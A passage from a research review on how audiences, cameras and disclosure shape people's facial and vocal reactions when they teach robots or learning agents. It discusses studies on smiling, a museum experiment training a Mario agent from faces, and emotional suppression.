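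Bowlers take time to turn round, though, and a smile may simply come a second or two after the pins fall. Kraut and Johnston's other observations don't have this problem. Of 663 pedestrians, those who were talking were much more likely to smile, while pleasant weather made only a slight difference. Among 3,726 faces at a hockey game, fans smiled both when they were socially involved and when things went well for their team. Of these groups, the hockey fans are closest to a teacher who wants the robot to succeed. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, a short piece about a US senator giving the research a mock award for wasting public money, Kraut says that others have replicated it several times.

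### Smiling alone

*Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (Fridlund, 1991) tested whether company affects smiling when it is only imagined. Sixty-four students watched a 13-minute video of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. Sixteen came to the laboratory by themselves and watched alone. The others each brought a friend, and Fridlund divided them into three groups. The first group watched beside the friend. The second watched alone, believing that the friend was taking psychological tests down the hall. The third also watched alone, believing that the friend was watching the same video in another room. In fact, the absent friends were in the control room, following the experiment.

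Electrodes on the students' cheeks picked up activity in the muscle that pulls the corners of the mouth into a smile. To keep the students from thinking about their faces, Fridlund told them that the electrodes recorded brain waves, added dummy ones to the head and hand, and said that it didn't matter how they behaved. Afterwards the students rated how happy they had felt during the video. Fridlund also described the experiment to 24 psychology undergraduates who had not taken part and asked them to predict how much each group would smile.

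| How the student watched | Left cheek (log scale) | Right cheek (log scale) | Reported happiness (0–100) | Smiling others predicted (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.20 | 1.33 | 58.1 | 66.1 |
| Alone, friend supposedly taking tests | 1.28 | 1.32 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Alone, friend supposedly watching elsewhere | 1.44 | 1.43 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Beside the friend | 1.45 | 1.44 | 65.4 | 84.8 |

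The cheek figures are logarithms, so small differences between them can represent large differences in activity. Activity in the left cheek was nearly twice as high beside a friend as alone, and activity in the right cheek was about a third higher. Students who only believed that a friend was watching the same video smiled as much as those beside a friend, which the undergraduates had not expected. The differences in happiness could be due to chance, and happier students did not reliably smile more.

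There is weaker evidence that what the absent friend is doing matters. The students whose friends were supposedly taking tests differed from those who came alone only in the left cheek, and Fridlund was cautious about that comparison. The groups were also small, and the students who watched alone had been recruited differently from the rest.

Fridlund concluded that people make faces in private for the same reasons as in public, because they imagine company. This fits an earlier experiment, *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery* (Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues, 1990), in which people imagined enjoying themselves alone or with others and smiled more when they imagined more company. In a later version of this view, Fridlund argues that faces are ways of influencing other people, not displays of emotion. Young (2018) calls this later version controversial in *A radical new theory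 proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays*.

People can also treat animals and objects as company. Fridlund's examples of being social while alone include talking to houseplants and stray golf balls. He also describes a study in which people watched films of a monkey, a dog and the ocean alone in a room. They reported being equally happy during all three, but smiled a good deal at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. If people respond to robots in the same way, a teacher may smile more at a robot that looks alive than at an equally successful one that doesn't.

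### What emotion adds

One objection to the theory is that nobody can ever rule out an imaginary companion. Fridlund replied that researchers can still vary how social a situation is and see whether faces change with it. His experiment could show the effect of company but had little chance of showing the effect of emotion, because everyone watched the same video and reported similar happiness. Fridlund acknowledged that emotion might have contributed equally in all four groups.

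In *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State* (1994), Ursula Hess and colleagues varied the strength of the emotional material, the company people had, and how they were related to the audience. They report that none of the three predicted the strength of expressions satisfactorily without the others. In *Felt emotion and social context determine the intensity of smiles* (2013), Gratch, Cheng and colleagues had people play a competitive video game against friends or strangers, secretly controlled who seemed to be winning, and used software to read the players' faces. Their result supports the earlier finding.

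A robot can learn from a teacher's face as long as the expression has some connection to the teacher's evaluation, but the wrong audience can break that connection. In *Smiling in Pain*, researchers applied painful and non-painful heat to people who were alone, with their partner or with an experimenter. People smiled most often with their partner and least often with the experimenter. Alone or with their partner, they smiled more during painful heat than non-painful heat. With the experimenter, they smiled about equally during both, so their smiles didn't indicate whether they were in pain.

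*Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* (Heesen, Szenteczki and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 80 people in the UK were filmed through their own webcams as they watched amusing, frightening and neutral film scenes, either alone or next to a friend, relative or partner. Faces moved more during the emotional scenes than during the neutral ones. Company made no reliable difference to movement across the whole face, but the mouth, cheeks and jaw moved more in company. Most movements around the eyes and brows stayed the same, and blinking was stronger when people were alone. Hand gestures such as covering the mouth were also more common in company, appearing in 29% of amusing scenes, compared with 17% for people watching alone.

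Heesen and colleagues suggest that the lower face serves communication more because people have more voluntary control over it. Their participants were mostly white women studying in the UK, and the pairs sat side by side rather than face to face, so the pattern may differ with other people and settings. The pattern is inconvenient for a robot because the movements that depend most on company include the raised lip corners and cheeks of a smile. A decoder that relied more on the brows might be less sensitive to the audience, but it would lose information from the mouth about the teacher's evaluation.

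### Cameras and eye trackers

*An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* (Phaf and Rotteveel, 2023) compared how people reacted to pleasant and unpleasant smells in front of a visible observer or a hidden camera. People who knew someone was watching made easily recognizable faces, while those filmed secretly made fewer, although both groups rated the strong smells similarly. Secret filming is as close as an experiment can get to studying unobserved people, and the faces of the secretly filmed group showed less of what they thought about the smells.

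The smell experiment changed both the observer and the participants' knowledge of being observed. Cañigueral, Ward and Hamilton (2020), in *Effects of being watched on eye gaze and facial displays*, came closer to isolating the effect of a human viewer. An actor asked 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults about everyday preferences, such as whether they would rather see a fantasy film or a comedy. He appeared in a recording, on a video call or across the table. Participants wore eye trackers and were filmed in all three situations, but the actor could not see them when he appeared in a recording. When he could see them, the non-autistic participants made more facial expressions and looked at him less, and the autistic participants behaved much the same. The result for faces came from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that a live viewer affects people's expressions even when they already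 know that a camera is recording them.

Recording equipment also affects behaviour even when no one is watching live. Wong and Stephen (2019), in *Eye tracker as an implied social presence*, told some participants that an eye tracker was recording where they looked and led others to believe it was not. Participants who didn't know about the recording looked more at the chests and waists of the people on screen. Those who knew looked longer at the women's mouths and less at their eyes. This matters to roboticists because several of the robot studies use OpenFace, which measures gaze as well as facial movement.

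A camera's effect also depends on who will see the footage. *Implying social interaction and its influence on gaze behavior to the eyes* describes an experiment in which participants watched clips of strangers, and the researchers sometimes told them that the strangers would later see them in a webcam recording. When participants expected this, they looked less at the eyes of strangers described as high in status, but did not look less at the eyes of those described as low in status. A teacher may likewise react differently to a camera if she thinks the professor will watch the video than if she thinks no one will.

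The way researchers introduce a camera may also matter, although the evidence comes from the neighbouring field of facial-feedback research. This research tests whether moving one's face changes one's feelings, for example whether holding a pen in the teeth makes cartoons funnier. A meta-analysis that Phaf and Rotteveel discuss found a slightly smaller effect in people who knew about video recording (0.17 standard deviations) than in people who did not know or had no camera (0.24), with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. When Phaf and Rotteveel regrouped the studies, knowing about the camera seemed to strengthen the effect if an experimenter or other people were present and to weaken it if nobody was. They suspect that a friendly experimenter who explains the camera makes it feel sociable, while on-screen instructions make it feel like surveillance. The regrouping was exploratory and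 concerns feelings, so we can't use it to predict how expressive a filmed teacher will be.

All these comparisons pool what people did over a session, so they show that a camera or viewer changes behaviour but not how long people take to stop thinking about it. Data on how reactions change over time come from people interacting with robots.

### Robots as an audience

People laugh far more in company than alone, so vocal cues may depend on whether teachers see a robot as company. *Social Facilitation of Laughter and Smiles in Preschool Children* cites a study in which students who kept a diary for a week were over 30 times more likely to laugh with others than alone, and over six times more likely to smile. Diaries probably miss some solitary laughs, but hardly enough to explain a difference this large.

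Kory and Kleinberger (2014), in *Social agent or machine?*, tested whether the way a robot is introduced affects whether people treat it as a social companion. Every participant spent ten minutes with the same robot, which the experimenter introduced in a social way to half of them and as a machine to the rest. People who saw the robot as more social spoke significantly more and had more expressive voices. Because this result is based on how people perceived the robot, it is possible that talkative people are simply quicker to see a robot as social. Even so, experimenters should be careful about how they introduce a robot. A researcher who says "he's still learning, so be patient with him" may get livelier voices than one who says "the system will now run", even if neither mentions what the microphone is for.

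A robot's face also affects its partner's face. Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2018), in *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns*, had 27 students play 32 dice games with an android made to look like Albert Einstein, sometimes as a teammate and sometimes as an opponent. In half of the games, the android smiled if it had won and frowned if it had lost. In the rest, text on a screen announced the result. An opponent's smile therefore meant that the student had lost. In an earlier experiment, people who simply watched the same android had copied its smiles and frowns, but the dice players did not. They smiled more when they won, whether they learned it from the android's smile or its frown.

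This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read evaluations from faces, since the players' expressions followed their own wins and losses and not the android's expression. But when the android's face gave the result, students smiled more in games against it than in games alongside it, whoever won. If a decoder had treated each smile as approval, its output would have suggested that students preferred the android as an opponent. Students frowned more at losses than at wins only when they learned the result from the android's face and not from the screen, though this difference did not appear in an analysis of only the last three seconds of each reaction. Hofree and colleagues call this finding preliminary and note that a face may simply attract more attention than a line of text.

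Neither experiment varied whether the machine responded to the person's face, as a robot that learns from faces does. *Being watched*, a review of gaze research, notes that people looking at a picture know it can't see them and so have no reason to signal to it. A robot that changes course after a frown gives its teacher a reason to signal. It may also influence the teacher without the teacher noticing, as Pfungst influenced his subjects.

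### Why reactions fade

The most useful evidence on how reactions change during a session with a robot comes from Candon and colleagues, who found that facial activity declined. In their study, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with a humanoid Nao robot in about 35 minutes. The robot stayed on its own side of the screen in the first two games. It crossed to the player's side to help three times in each of games 3 and 4, and once in each of games 5 and 6, after it had destroyed all the enemies on its own side. Players' faces were more active during every crossing in games 3 and 4 than during the crossings in games 5 and 6.

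The simplest explanation is that the robot behaved differently, because a late crossing after it has finished its own work may be less interesting than three crossings in the middle of a fight. But this can't be the whole explanation, because faces were also more active during the first crossing of game 3 than during the third crossing of game 4, and the robot followed the same strategy in both games. By game 4 the players had seen the robot come over to help several times, so the novelty may have worn off.

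Getting used to the camera could also explain the decline, but only if the camera had made players more expressive at first. The psychologist Fritz Strack has proposed that video recording makes people self-conscious and dampens their emotional responses. If so, players who forgot the camera should have become more expressive. The Space Invaders data can't separate the effect of the camera from the effect of novelty, since both wear off with time. Researchers could separate them by reminding half of the players about the camera midway and having the robot do something new for the other half.

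In the photography study, the camera was hard to forget. The robot photographer, called Shutter, had a screen for a face and a camera on its head, and it took six pictures of each of the 40 people. Before each picture it performed four actions, such as telling a joke, turning its face away or asking the person to smile. Facial activity declined slightly over the 24 actions, but this trend explains little of the variation, and activity rose within each group of four. Perhaps people were preparing their faces for the picture. Some of their smiles were deliberate, because the robot had asked for them. People also spent part of the session, which lasted 45 minutes to an hour, rating the robot and answering surveys, so the overall decline may just be due to tiredness.

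Whatever the cause, the decline makes reactions harder to interpret, because a face that would have meant mild interest in the first game may mean strong approval in the sixth. Candon and colleagues point out that most existing systems interpret a reaction from a single moment or a short stretch of video, and recommend that decoders take the history of the interaction into account. A decoder that compared each reaction with the same teacher's recent ones would handle a gradual decline better than one that compared every face with a fixed standard. It still could not tell whether a teacher who had become less expressive was content, bored or no longer paying attention.

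### No laboratory teacher is unobserved

Fridlund doubted that anyone alone in a psychology laboratory could be certain that nobody was watching. He thought the experimenter and the equipment might have served as an audience for all of his students, including those who came alone. The webcams recording the people who watched alone in the experiment by Heesen and colleagues might have done the same. In robot teaching, the people who played with Nao and the EMPATHIC observers knew they were being filmed. Teachers in a laboratory study have consented to take part, so they know that someone is studying them even if they don't know how their facial expressions will be used.

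An experiment on disclosure therefore compares teachers who know that researchers are filming them with teachers who also know that the robot learns from the film, so both groups are watched. The difference could be small because the first group already has an audience. Fridlund's students smiled no more with a friend beside them than when they thought the friend was watching the same video elsewhere, so another audience may add little once people feel they have one. A small difference would not mean that people react the same way in private.

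The problem is greater for a robot that leaves the laboratory. If engineers train its decoder on students who know they are being filmed, then install the robot in the kitchen of someone who has stopped thinking about the camera, that person's reactions may be weaker than any in the training data. Judging by the results of Heesen and colleagues, the mouth and cheeks would change most, and a decoder trained to rely on visible smiles might miss that the person was pleased.

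## Exaggeration when trainers are told that their faces count

The study in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* seems to be the closest anyone has come to an experiment on disclosure. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors trained a software agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros, and the researchers told about half of them that their facial expressions would train it along with their key presses.

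### Training Mario in a museum

The visitors were between 6 and 72 years old and took part in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. Each sat at a separate table, facing away from the others, with a camera on the screen in front of them. Everyone signed a consent form that covered the recording, with a parent's consent for anyone under 18. Each visitor then had up to 15 minutes to train their own agent.

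The agent was a TAMER learner, and each key press was worth +1 or −1. A separate game score gave 100 points for finishing a level, one for each coin or dead monster, and minus ten for dying. The agent did not learn from this score, but a chart at the top of the screen showed it to the teacher.

The researchers told some teachers that happy expressions would count as positive reward and sad ones as negative, and asked them to make the matching face whenever they pressed a key. They also showed some teachers a leaderboard with the first names, latest scores and ranks of everyone in the group. Some teachers got both the instruction and the leaderboard, some got only one, and some got neither.

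In all four conditions, only the keys trained the agent, despite what the researchers had told the teachers about their faces. Software could not read faces accurately enough in real time in a museum. The teachers could not easily notice this, because they pressed the key as they made the face, and the agent responded to the key. The experiment can therefore show what teachers do when they believe their faces count, but not how they adapt once a learner really responds to their faces.

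The researchers expected the instruction to produce worse agents by distracting teachers from the keys. They also gave the teachers no practice, because they were concerned that people would get tired of making expressions. That concern is awkward for a method whose main attraction is that facial expressions take no effort, since having to remember to make an expression is work, much like pressing a key.

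Teachers who were told that their faces counted pressed the keys about as often as those who were not. In every condition, key presses increased at first and then fell sharply, so the instruction did not keep teachers pressing them for longer. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report on the same experiment, reports that the instruction made female teachers train worse agents, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008). Making faces may have taken their attention away from the game, but the result is for one subgroup, and analyses that divide people by age and sex often find differences by chance.

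### How much the faces moved

The researchers excluded 63 visitors from the analysis, most of whom had misunderstood the instructions, pressed the keys at random or interrupted their relatives, leaving 498. Software tracked 512 points on each face, 20 times a second, and subtracted the movements of the head as a whole. The researchers calculated how widely each point moved from one second before each key press to one second after. They averaged the results for each teacher and compared the conditions point by point.

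The instruction made the area around the mouth more active in teachers without a leaderboard, and the mouth, upper cheeks and forehead more active in teachers with one. The researchers concluded that the teachers exaggerated their expressions. It makes sense that the mouth changed in both comparisons, because people have more voluntary control over the lower face than the upper. Heesen and colleagues made this point when they found that having company affects the mouth more than the brows.

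The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose a two-second window partly because the differences between conditions were largest at that length, so the differences would probably be smaller in new data. They also used one-tailed tests, which could detect more movement but couldn't show that teachers in a condition held back. For each point, they tested sideways and vertical movement separately, then squared the two p-values, added them and took the square root. This method is nonstandard but strict, because the result can be below 0.05 only if both p-values are.

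Testing so many points is a bigger problem. About one point in 500 would pass this test by chance if sideways and vertical movement were unrelated, and about one in 28 would if they always went together. With 512 points, between one and 18 would pass by chance on average. The researchers describe no correction for this. Neighbouring points on a face also move together, so points that passed by chance would tend to form a patch that could look like a meaningful region. In most of the comparisons, all 512 points moved more in the condition the researchers expected to be livelier, but they acknowledge that this may also be because the points move together.

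The measure also can't show that a teacher exaggerated a reaction she was already having. It records movement, so a teacher who felt nothing but smiled because the researchers had asked her to would also count as more expressive. The experiment had no independent evidence of an underlying reaction, which exaggeration in the strict sense requires.

### What the decoder could read

The researchers then trained a decoder on the two-second clips, using about 207,000 key presses. One neural network described the face in each frame, and a second followed how it changed between frames and guessed whether the teacher had pressed the positive or the negative key. They always tested the decoder on people whose faces it had not seen in training, which is stricter than some later work. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), for example, describes models that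 can recognize repeated robot errors from a person's reactions, but does not evaluate them on entirely new people.

| Condition | Teachers kept | Positive presses read correctly | Negative presses read correctly | All presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Face instruction | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Leaderboard and face instruction | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% |

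Random guessing was right about half the time in every condition. The instruction added four percentage points without the leaderboard and five with it. The leaderboard added seven points without the instruction and eight with it.

The share of positive presses differed between conditions, which could have distorted these figures. Judging by the results for random guessing, which copied the mix in each condition, the share was about 42% with the instruction alone and about 58% with both changes. A decoder can raise its overall accuracy on an uneven mix by favouring the more common answer. Averaging the positive and negative columns removes most of this advantage and leaves the conditions in the same order, at 65.5%, 69%, 72.5% and 77%.

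It is harder to know how much a difference of four points means. The researchers compared each condition with random guessing, but not with the others. Cui and colleagues found that some people's faces are much easier to read than others', so with about a hundred teachers in a condition, part of the gap could depend on who ended up in it. Relatives also trained side by side and may have affected one another. The leaderboard conditions had more teachers, so if the researchers trained a separate decoder for each condition, as their figures for random guessing suggest, those decoders would have had more data to learn from. That can't explain why the instruction alone raised accuracy, because that condition had the fewest teachers. The instruction raised accuracy both with and without the leaderboard, and the movement data point the same way, so a small real effect is more likely than none.

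### A learner trained on the decoder's guesses

No agent had learned from faces during the experiment, so the researchers simulated one. In the recording of each teacher's session, they replaced every key press with the decoder's prediction from the teacher's face at that moment, then trained a new agent on the result. They tested the agent on 20 games after every 200 time steps. For comparison, they trained other agents on random feedback, on the original key presses, and on the key presses reduced to good or bad.

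In three of the four conditions, the agent that learned from faces did only a little better than the one that learned from random feedback. This was true even with the instruction alone, where the decoder was more accurate than the one for teachers who only had the keys. With both the leaderboard and the instruction, the agent that learned from faces scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 for the agent trained on simplified key presses. Finishing a level is worth 100, so neither played well.

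All the simulated agents improved quickly and then got worse. The researchers think this happened because teachers moved on to harder lessons, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points and made the agent unlearn running to the right. Agents trained on the original key presses recovered, but those trained on simplified ones did not. The researchers therefore suggest that a decoder should estimate how strongly a teacher approves, not just whether she does.

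The simulation was also limited because the agents learned from recorded events. If the decoder's mistakes had taught an agent to run into monsters, a real teacher would have seen this and reacted, but the simulated agent kept receiving reactions to a different agent that had learned from the key presses. The researchers also showed the simulated agent only moments when the teacher had pressed a key, whereas a real robot would have to work out whether a smile was about what it had just done.

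### More than a disclosure

The experiment is weaker evidence about disclosure than its design first suggests, because the researchers not only told teachers how the film would be used but also asked them for a particular expression at a particular time. Cui and colleagues were therefore right to class it with studies that ask people to teach with their faces. A teacher who is told only that the learner is watching her face has to decide how to respond. She might perform for the camera, ignore it, or become self-conscious, as Pfungst's two informed subjects did when their head movements dwindled. The museum teachers had less reason to become tense because they knew what was expected of them. A condition in which teachers learned the camera's purpose but received no further instruction would have separated the effect of knowing from the effect of being asked.

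The instruction may also have improved the decoder's accuracy without making the faces more informative about what teachers felt, because accuracy here means agreement with the key. A girl might find it hilarious when Mario falls into a pit, but press the negative key because she wants the agent to stop doing it. Without the instruction, she laughs as she presses, and a decoder that takes the laugh for approval counts as wrong. With the instruction, she makes a sad face, and the decoder counts as right. The sad face is more useful to an agent that needs to learn to jump over pits, because it agrees with what she wants to teach. But it adds no information beyond the key press, and it hides her amusement.

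Timing could also account for part of the improvement. The decoder used only the second before and the second after each key press, and the researchers asked teachers to make their faces as they pressed the key. Spontaneous reactions aren't timed to a key press. In the EMPATHIC recordings, nods and frowns tended to come about a second and a half after an event, so some of the spontaneous reactions in the museum probably fell partly or wholly outside the decoder's window. The researchers accept that they still need to find out whether faces are useful when nobody presses a key, which is when faces would be most valuable.

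Teachers who were not given the instruction were also facing a camera, so their faces may already have been livelier or stiffer than in private. The decoder was still right about 66% of their presses, which shows that teachers' faces reveal some of what they think of the learner even when they have no reason to perform for it.

### The leaderboard did more than the instruction

The leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face, although the researchers never asked teachers with only a leaderboard to show anything. The decoder read positive presses correctly 75% of the time with the leaderboard and 62% without it, but read negative presses about equally well in both cases. The instruction raised accuracy by three or four points for both positive and negative presses. The leaderboard and the instruction differed significantly from each other in facial movement only around the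 eyebrows, mostly the right one, so the researchers said only that the leaderboard's effect on faces could be larger.

The leaderboard probably worked by making teachers care more about how their agents did. The relatives were unlikely to be making faces for one another, since they sat facing away from each other. Li and colleagues also found that competition produced better agents (p = 0.035) and helped the best teachers most. Cui and colleagues also tried to make observers care, by giving them a financial stake in the simulated bus. This is more encouraging for engineers than the effect of the instruction, because a teacher with a stake in the result shows more of her reaction without having to act. But a leaderboard also gives teachers reasons to smile or frown that have nothing to do with the agent's latest move, such as overtaking a relative.

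### Systems that ask for a face

Roboticists who want clear expressions have often just asked for them, and their results show how well deliberate expressions can work. In an early example summarized in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a robot learned faster when it received extra reward from a person's expressions than when it learned alone. The software needed nine stickers on the person's face to follow the expressions, which would have made it hard for the person to forget the camera.

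Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) went furthest in this direction in *Face valuing*. They simulated an artificial hand that has to choose the right grip for each object. Their program chose among several grips and then moved towards the object. If the user disliked the choice, she pressed a button, which gave the program a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start. One version of the program kept track of which grip it was using and which object it faced. The other received only the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and had to learn which facial expressions came before a button press.

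The researchers asked the user to be "as expressive as possible" and to use simple, repeatable expressions. In the hardest test, with a new object in every round, the system needed an average of 137.4 button presses over 15 rounds when it used her face and 623.6 when it did not. When there were only two grips to choose from, the button alone worked better. All the results come from one well-trained user, who did not know which version was running but may have been able to guess from how it behaved.

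The version that used the face learned to go through the grips one after another until the user made an approving expression, and only then moved forward. Veeriah and colleagues distinguish their method from systems that use the face as a control, because their program learns the value of facial expressions. In practice, though, the user's smile controlled when the program moved forward. This also explains how the program could handle objects it had never seen, since it didn't need to know anything about them if the user signalled when to stop. She pressed the button far less often, but she had to watch each grip and respond with her face.

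With this method, a user's deliberate expressions need only be consistent. She doesn't have to mean them or choose sensible ones. The program learns from the button what each face predicts, so a user who always raised her eyebrows for a good grip and smiled for a bad one could teach it just as well. It would have trouble with someone who smiled sometimes from pleasure and sometimes from frustration, because the same face would predict both approval and a press of the button.

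In the *DQN-TAMER* demonstration, a small car robot explored a maze while a network sorted a person's expressions into eight categories. A fixed rule gave the robot +1 for a happy face and −1 for an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one. The network mixed up positive and negative expressions about 15% of the time, but the robot still learned to find its way. The researchers call this signal "natural reaction", but the rule suits someone who smiles deliberately to mean "good". EMPATHIC's observers smiled after both good and bad events, which would have confused the robot. It is also hard to tell how much the faces helped, because the method combines human feedback with the robot's own reward for reaching the goal and gives the human feedback less weight over time. The systematic comparisons all used simulated observers, which don't reproduce human boredom or badly timed smiles.

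### Exaggerated voices

In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues had people talk, without a script, to a robotic dinosaur as it chose which toy buildings to knock down. The teachers spontaneously made intensely emotional sounds, and changed how they spoke depending on how well the robot had been doing. A strong vocal reaction can evidently be a person's ordinary way of talking to something she is teaching, so a decoder can't identify exaggeration from intensity alone.

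The teachers also spoke before the robot had finished. TAMER matches each key press to the last few actions, which makes sense if people judge what they have just seen. Someone who cries "no, no, no" as the dinosaur turns towards the wrong building is trying to prevent an action. A learner that matches feedback only to past actions would apply the cry to whatever the dinosaur did before. Kim and colleagues suggest that traditional machine learning methods may need to change to use vocal feedback like this. The tone of such a cry is also as hard to classify as the dog trainer's habitual praise.

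Some roboticists use this directed quality instead of treating it as contamination. Breazeal and Aryananda (2002) programmed Kismet, a robot with the social abilities of an infant, to recognize tone of voice. Kismet distinguishes praise, prohibition, bids for attention and comfort, all of which people address to a listener on purpose. Because people already intend the robot to hear them, telling them that it is listening for their tone would reveal much less than telling someone that a camera is reading her face.

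Researchers have sometimes asked for exaggerated speech, as they have for exaggerated faces. In *Towards using prosody to scaffold lexical meaning in robots*, Saunders, Lehmann and colleagues asked people to speak to a robot as if it were a child. They measured pitch, loudness and word length to see whether the robot could use them to learn what words mean. The instruction resembles the one in the museum because it tells speakers how to sound as well as who is listening. The recordings can show how people speak when they pretend to talk to a child, but not whether they would have spoken to the robot that way without being asked.

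Teachers who know that a machine is listening may well exaggerate their speech for a reason that has little to do with emotion, which is to make their words clearer. Many people have done this with a telephone system that misheard them, repeating a sentence slowly, loudly and very distinctly. A decoder trained to find emotion in the voice could then misclassify careful speech as angry, because both are loud and have hard emphasis. Asking teachers to speak clearly could increase these errors even as it improved the recognition of their words.

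### Later experiments

No experiment from 2023 to 2026 seems to have varied what teachers are told about their faces or voices, so the museum study remains the best evidence. Researchers have instead varied what the robot does. Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, changed the emotions a robot displayed and measured how its teachers behaved. The robot's emotions could affect the teachers' expressions, but the experiment did not vary what teachers knew about how the robot used those expressions.

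Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, came closer by having a robot remind people to give feedback during games of Space Invaders. Some reminders were about the team and others about the individual, and they came at different points in the game. Both the wording and the timing affected how people gave feedback. But the reminders were about pressing keys. Candon treats facial expressions separately, as signals that people "leak", meaning that they appear without being asked for, not that people try to hide them. Such a design could test whether people also become more expressive after a reminder about the keys.

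Participants in *Why the face?* (2025) knew that the researchers were interested in their faces. While they watched 30 videos, a camera device worn around the neck tracked their expressions and a webcam filmed them. They had first copied a series of facial movements from a video to calibrate the device, so the study measured reactions to robot errors in people who had just moved their faces on purpose. Since everyone followed the same procedure, the study can't show whether this practice made the later reactions stronger or more self-conscious.

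A robot's behaviour can also reveal that it reads faces. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) describes an experiment in which a delivery robot that sometimes failed brought items to 40 people. Each person met one version that took account of their emotions and one that did not. After a failure, the first version sent a clip of the person's reaction to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, which described the emotion, and the robot adapted its spoken apology to that emotion. Someone who hears a robot apologize for the annoyance she feels may well conclude that it is watching her face. If she reacts differently to the next failure, the apology may have changed her mood or made her aware of being watched, and researchers would need to ask what she had worked out to tell which.

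## Suppression: reactions that teachers hold back

Teachers who learn that a robot reads their faces may also suppress reactions, which means holding back ones that would otherwise show. Gross and John (2003) give the example of a card player who keeps a poker face to hide excitement about a great hand.

A teacher's face can also stay still when the teacher isn't holding back a reaction. The teacher may not care which block the robot picks up, or may care a great deal but have a face that seldom moves. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, cites research finding that Americans scowl only about a third of the time when they are angry, so the absence of a scowl is weak evidence that someone is hiding anger.

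Some people hide their feelings out of habit. In Gross and John's research, people who said they usually did so were less expressive, and people who knew them agreed. Such a teacher would probably keep a still face whether or not she knew what the camera was for, so her stillness would not be evidence that disclosure causes suppression. To show that it does, researchers would have to find teachers who react visibly when they don't know what the camera is for and hold back when they do.

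### Why a teacher might hide a reaction

People learn from childhood which feelings they may show, to whom and when. Psychologists call these norms display rules. An adult who stifles a laugh at a formal ceremony is following one. Many people think that a good teacher should be patient with a beginner, and they may extend this to a robot. They may also hide their boredom to avoid offending the researcher in the room, who may have built the robot.

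These rules apply whether or not the robot reads faces, but telling teachers that it does gives them other reasons to hold back. A teacher may feel that her boredom is private, especially if the researchers will store a record of it. She may also worry about teaching the wrong thing. If she knows that a smile counts as praise, she has to hold back her laugh when the robot drops a cup. Her reaction is then also strategic feedback, because she chooses it for its effect on the learner.

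Teachers' reason for holding back determines which reactions disappear. Teachers who are being polite mostly hide annoyance and boredom, so the robot overestimates its performance. Teachers who worry about teaching the wrong thing hide their amusement at failures, which could help the robot because their remaining smiles would be easier to interpret.

Display rules also vary between cultures, and the effects of following them may vary too. *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007) reports that Americans with Western European values who habitually hid their feelings tended to do so to protect themselves. People with these values also became less responsive to their partners when the researchers had them hide their feelings during a face-to-face conversation. A teacher who hides a frown from a robot might also nod and glance at it less.

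### What happens when people hide their feelings

In *Emotional Suppression*, Gross and Levenson (1993) showed a short, disgusting film to 43 men and 42 women. They asked some participants just to watch, and others to behave so that an observer would not know they were feeling anything. The second group showed less emotion on their faces but reported just as much disgust. They moved less and their hearts beat more slowly, but they blinked more, and other measures, including skin conductance, suggested greater arousal.

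*Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) added a third instruction. Gross showed 120 students a one-minute film of an arm amputation, asking a third of them to watch it, a third to hide any feelings, and a third to think about it in a detached, technical way so that they would feel nothing. Raters who did not know which instruction each student had received judged how much disgust the student showed. The table gives the average change from the minute before the film. Higher skin conductance and a weaker pulse in the finger both indicate arousal.

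| Instruction | Disgust shown | Skin conductance | Strength of finger pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | +2.30 | +0.34 | −3.25 |
| Think about it unemotionally | +0.82 | +0.13 | −2.70 |
| Hide any feelings | +0.35 | +0.79 | −6.08 |

Both special instructions made students' faces less expressive, but for different reasons. The students who thought about the film unemotionally reported less disgust than those who just watched, so their faces reflected what they felt. Those who hid their feelings reported about as much disgust as those who just watched. Similarly, a robot's teacher might remind herself that beginners make mistakes and stop minding, or she might still mind but hide it. A decoder would get much the same input in both cases, even though she would still disapprove in the second.

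All the students knew that Gross was filming them, and those who just watched still showed plenty of disgust. So knowing about a camera does not by itself stop people from showing emotion. But the students told to hide their feelings showed signs of arousal, including a faster heartbeat, in the minute when they received that instruction, before the film began. Gross thought they were steeling themselves. A teacher who has just learned that the robot will be watching her face may do the same.

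Hiding amusement affects people differently from hiding disgust. In *Hiding feelings* (1997), Gross and Levenson showed sad, neutral and amusing films to 180 women and had half of them hide their reactions. The women who hid their reactions reported less amusement than those who simply watched. A teacher who keeps a straight face at a robot's success may therefore be slightly less pleased with it. During the neutral film, hiding reactions made the women's faces less expressive but had no measurable effect on their bodies, which suggests that the extra arousal during suppression comes from holding back a feeling and not simply from keeping still.

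Hiding feelings also takes attention. *Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002) describes an experiment in which people who hid their reactions to slides remembered less of the information that came with each slide. The loss was as large for mild slides as for upsetting ones. Gross suspects that people were busy giving themselves instructions such as "I need to keep my face still". A teacher who hides her reactions may miss some of what the robot does, and her key presses, as well as her facial expressions, could become less accurate.

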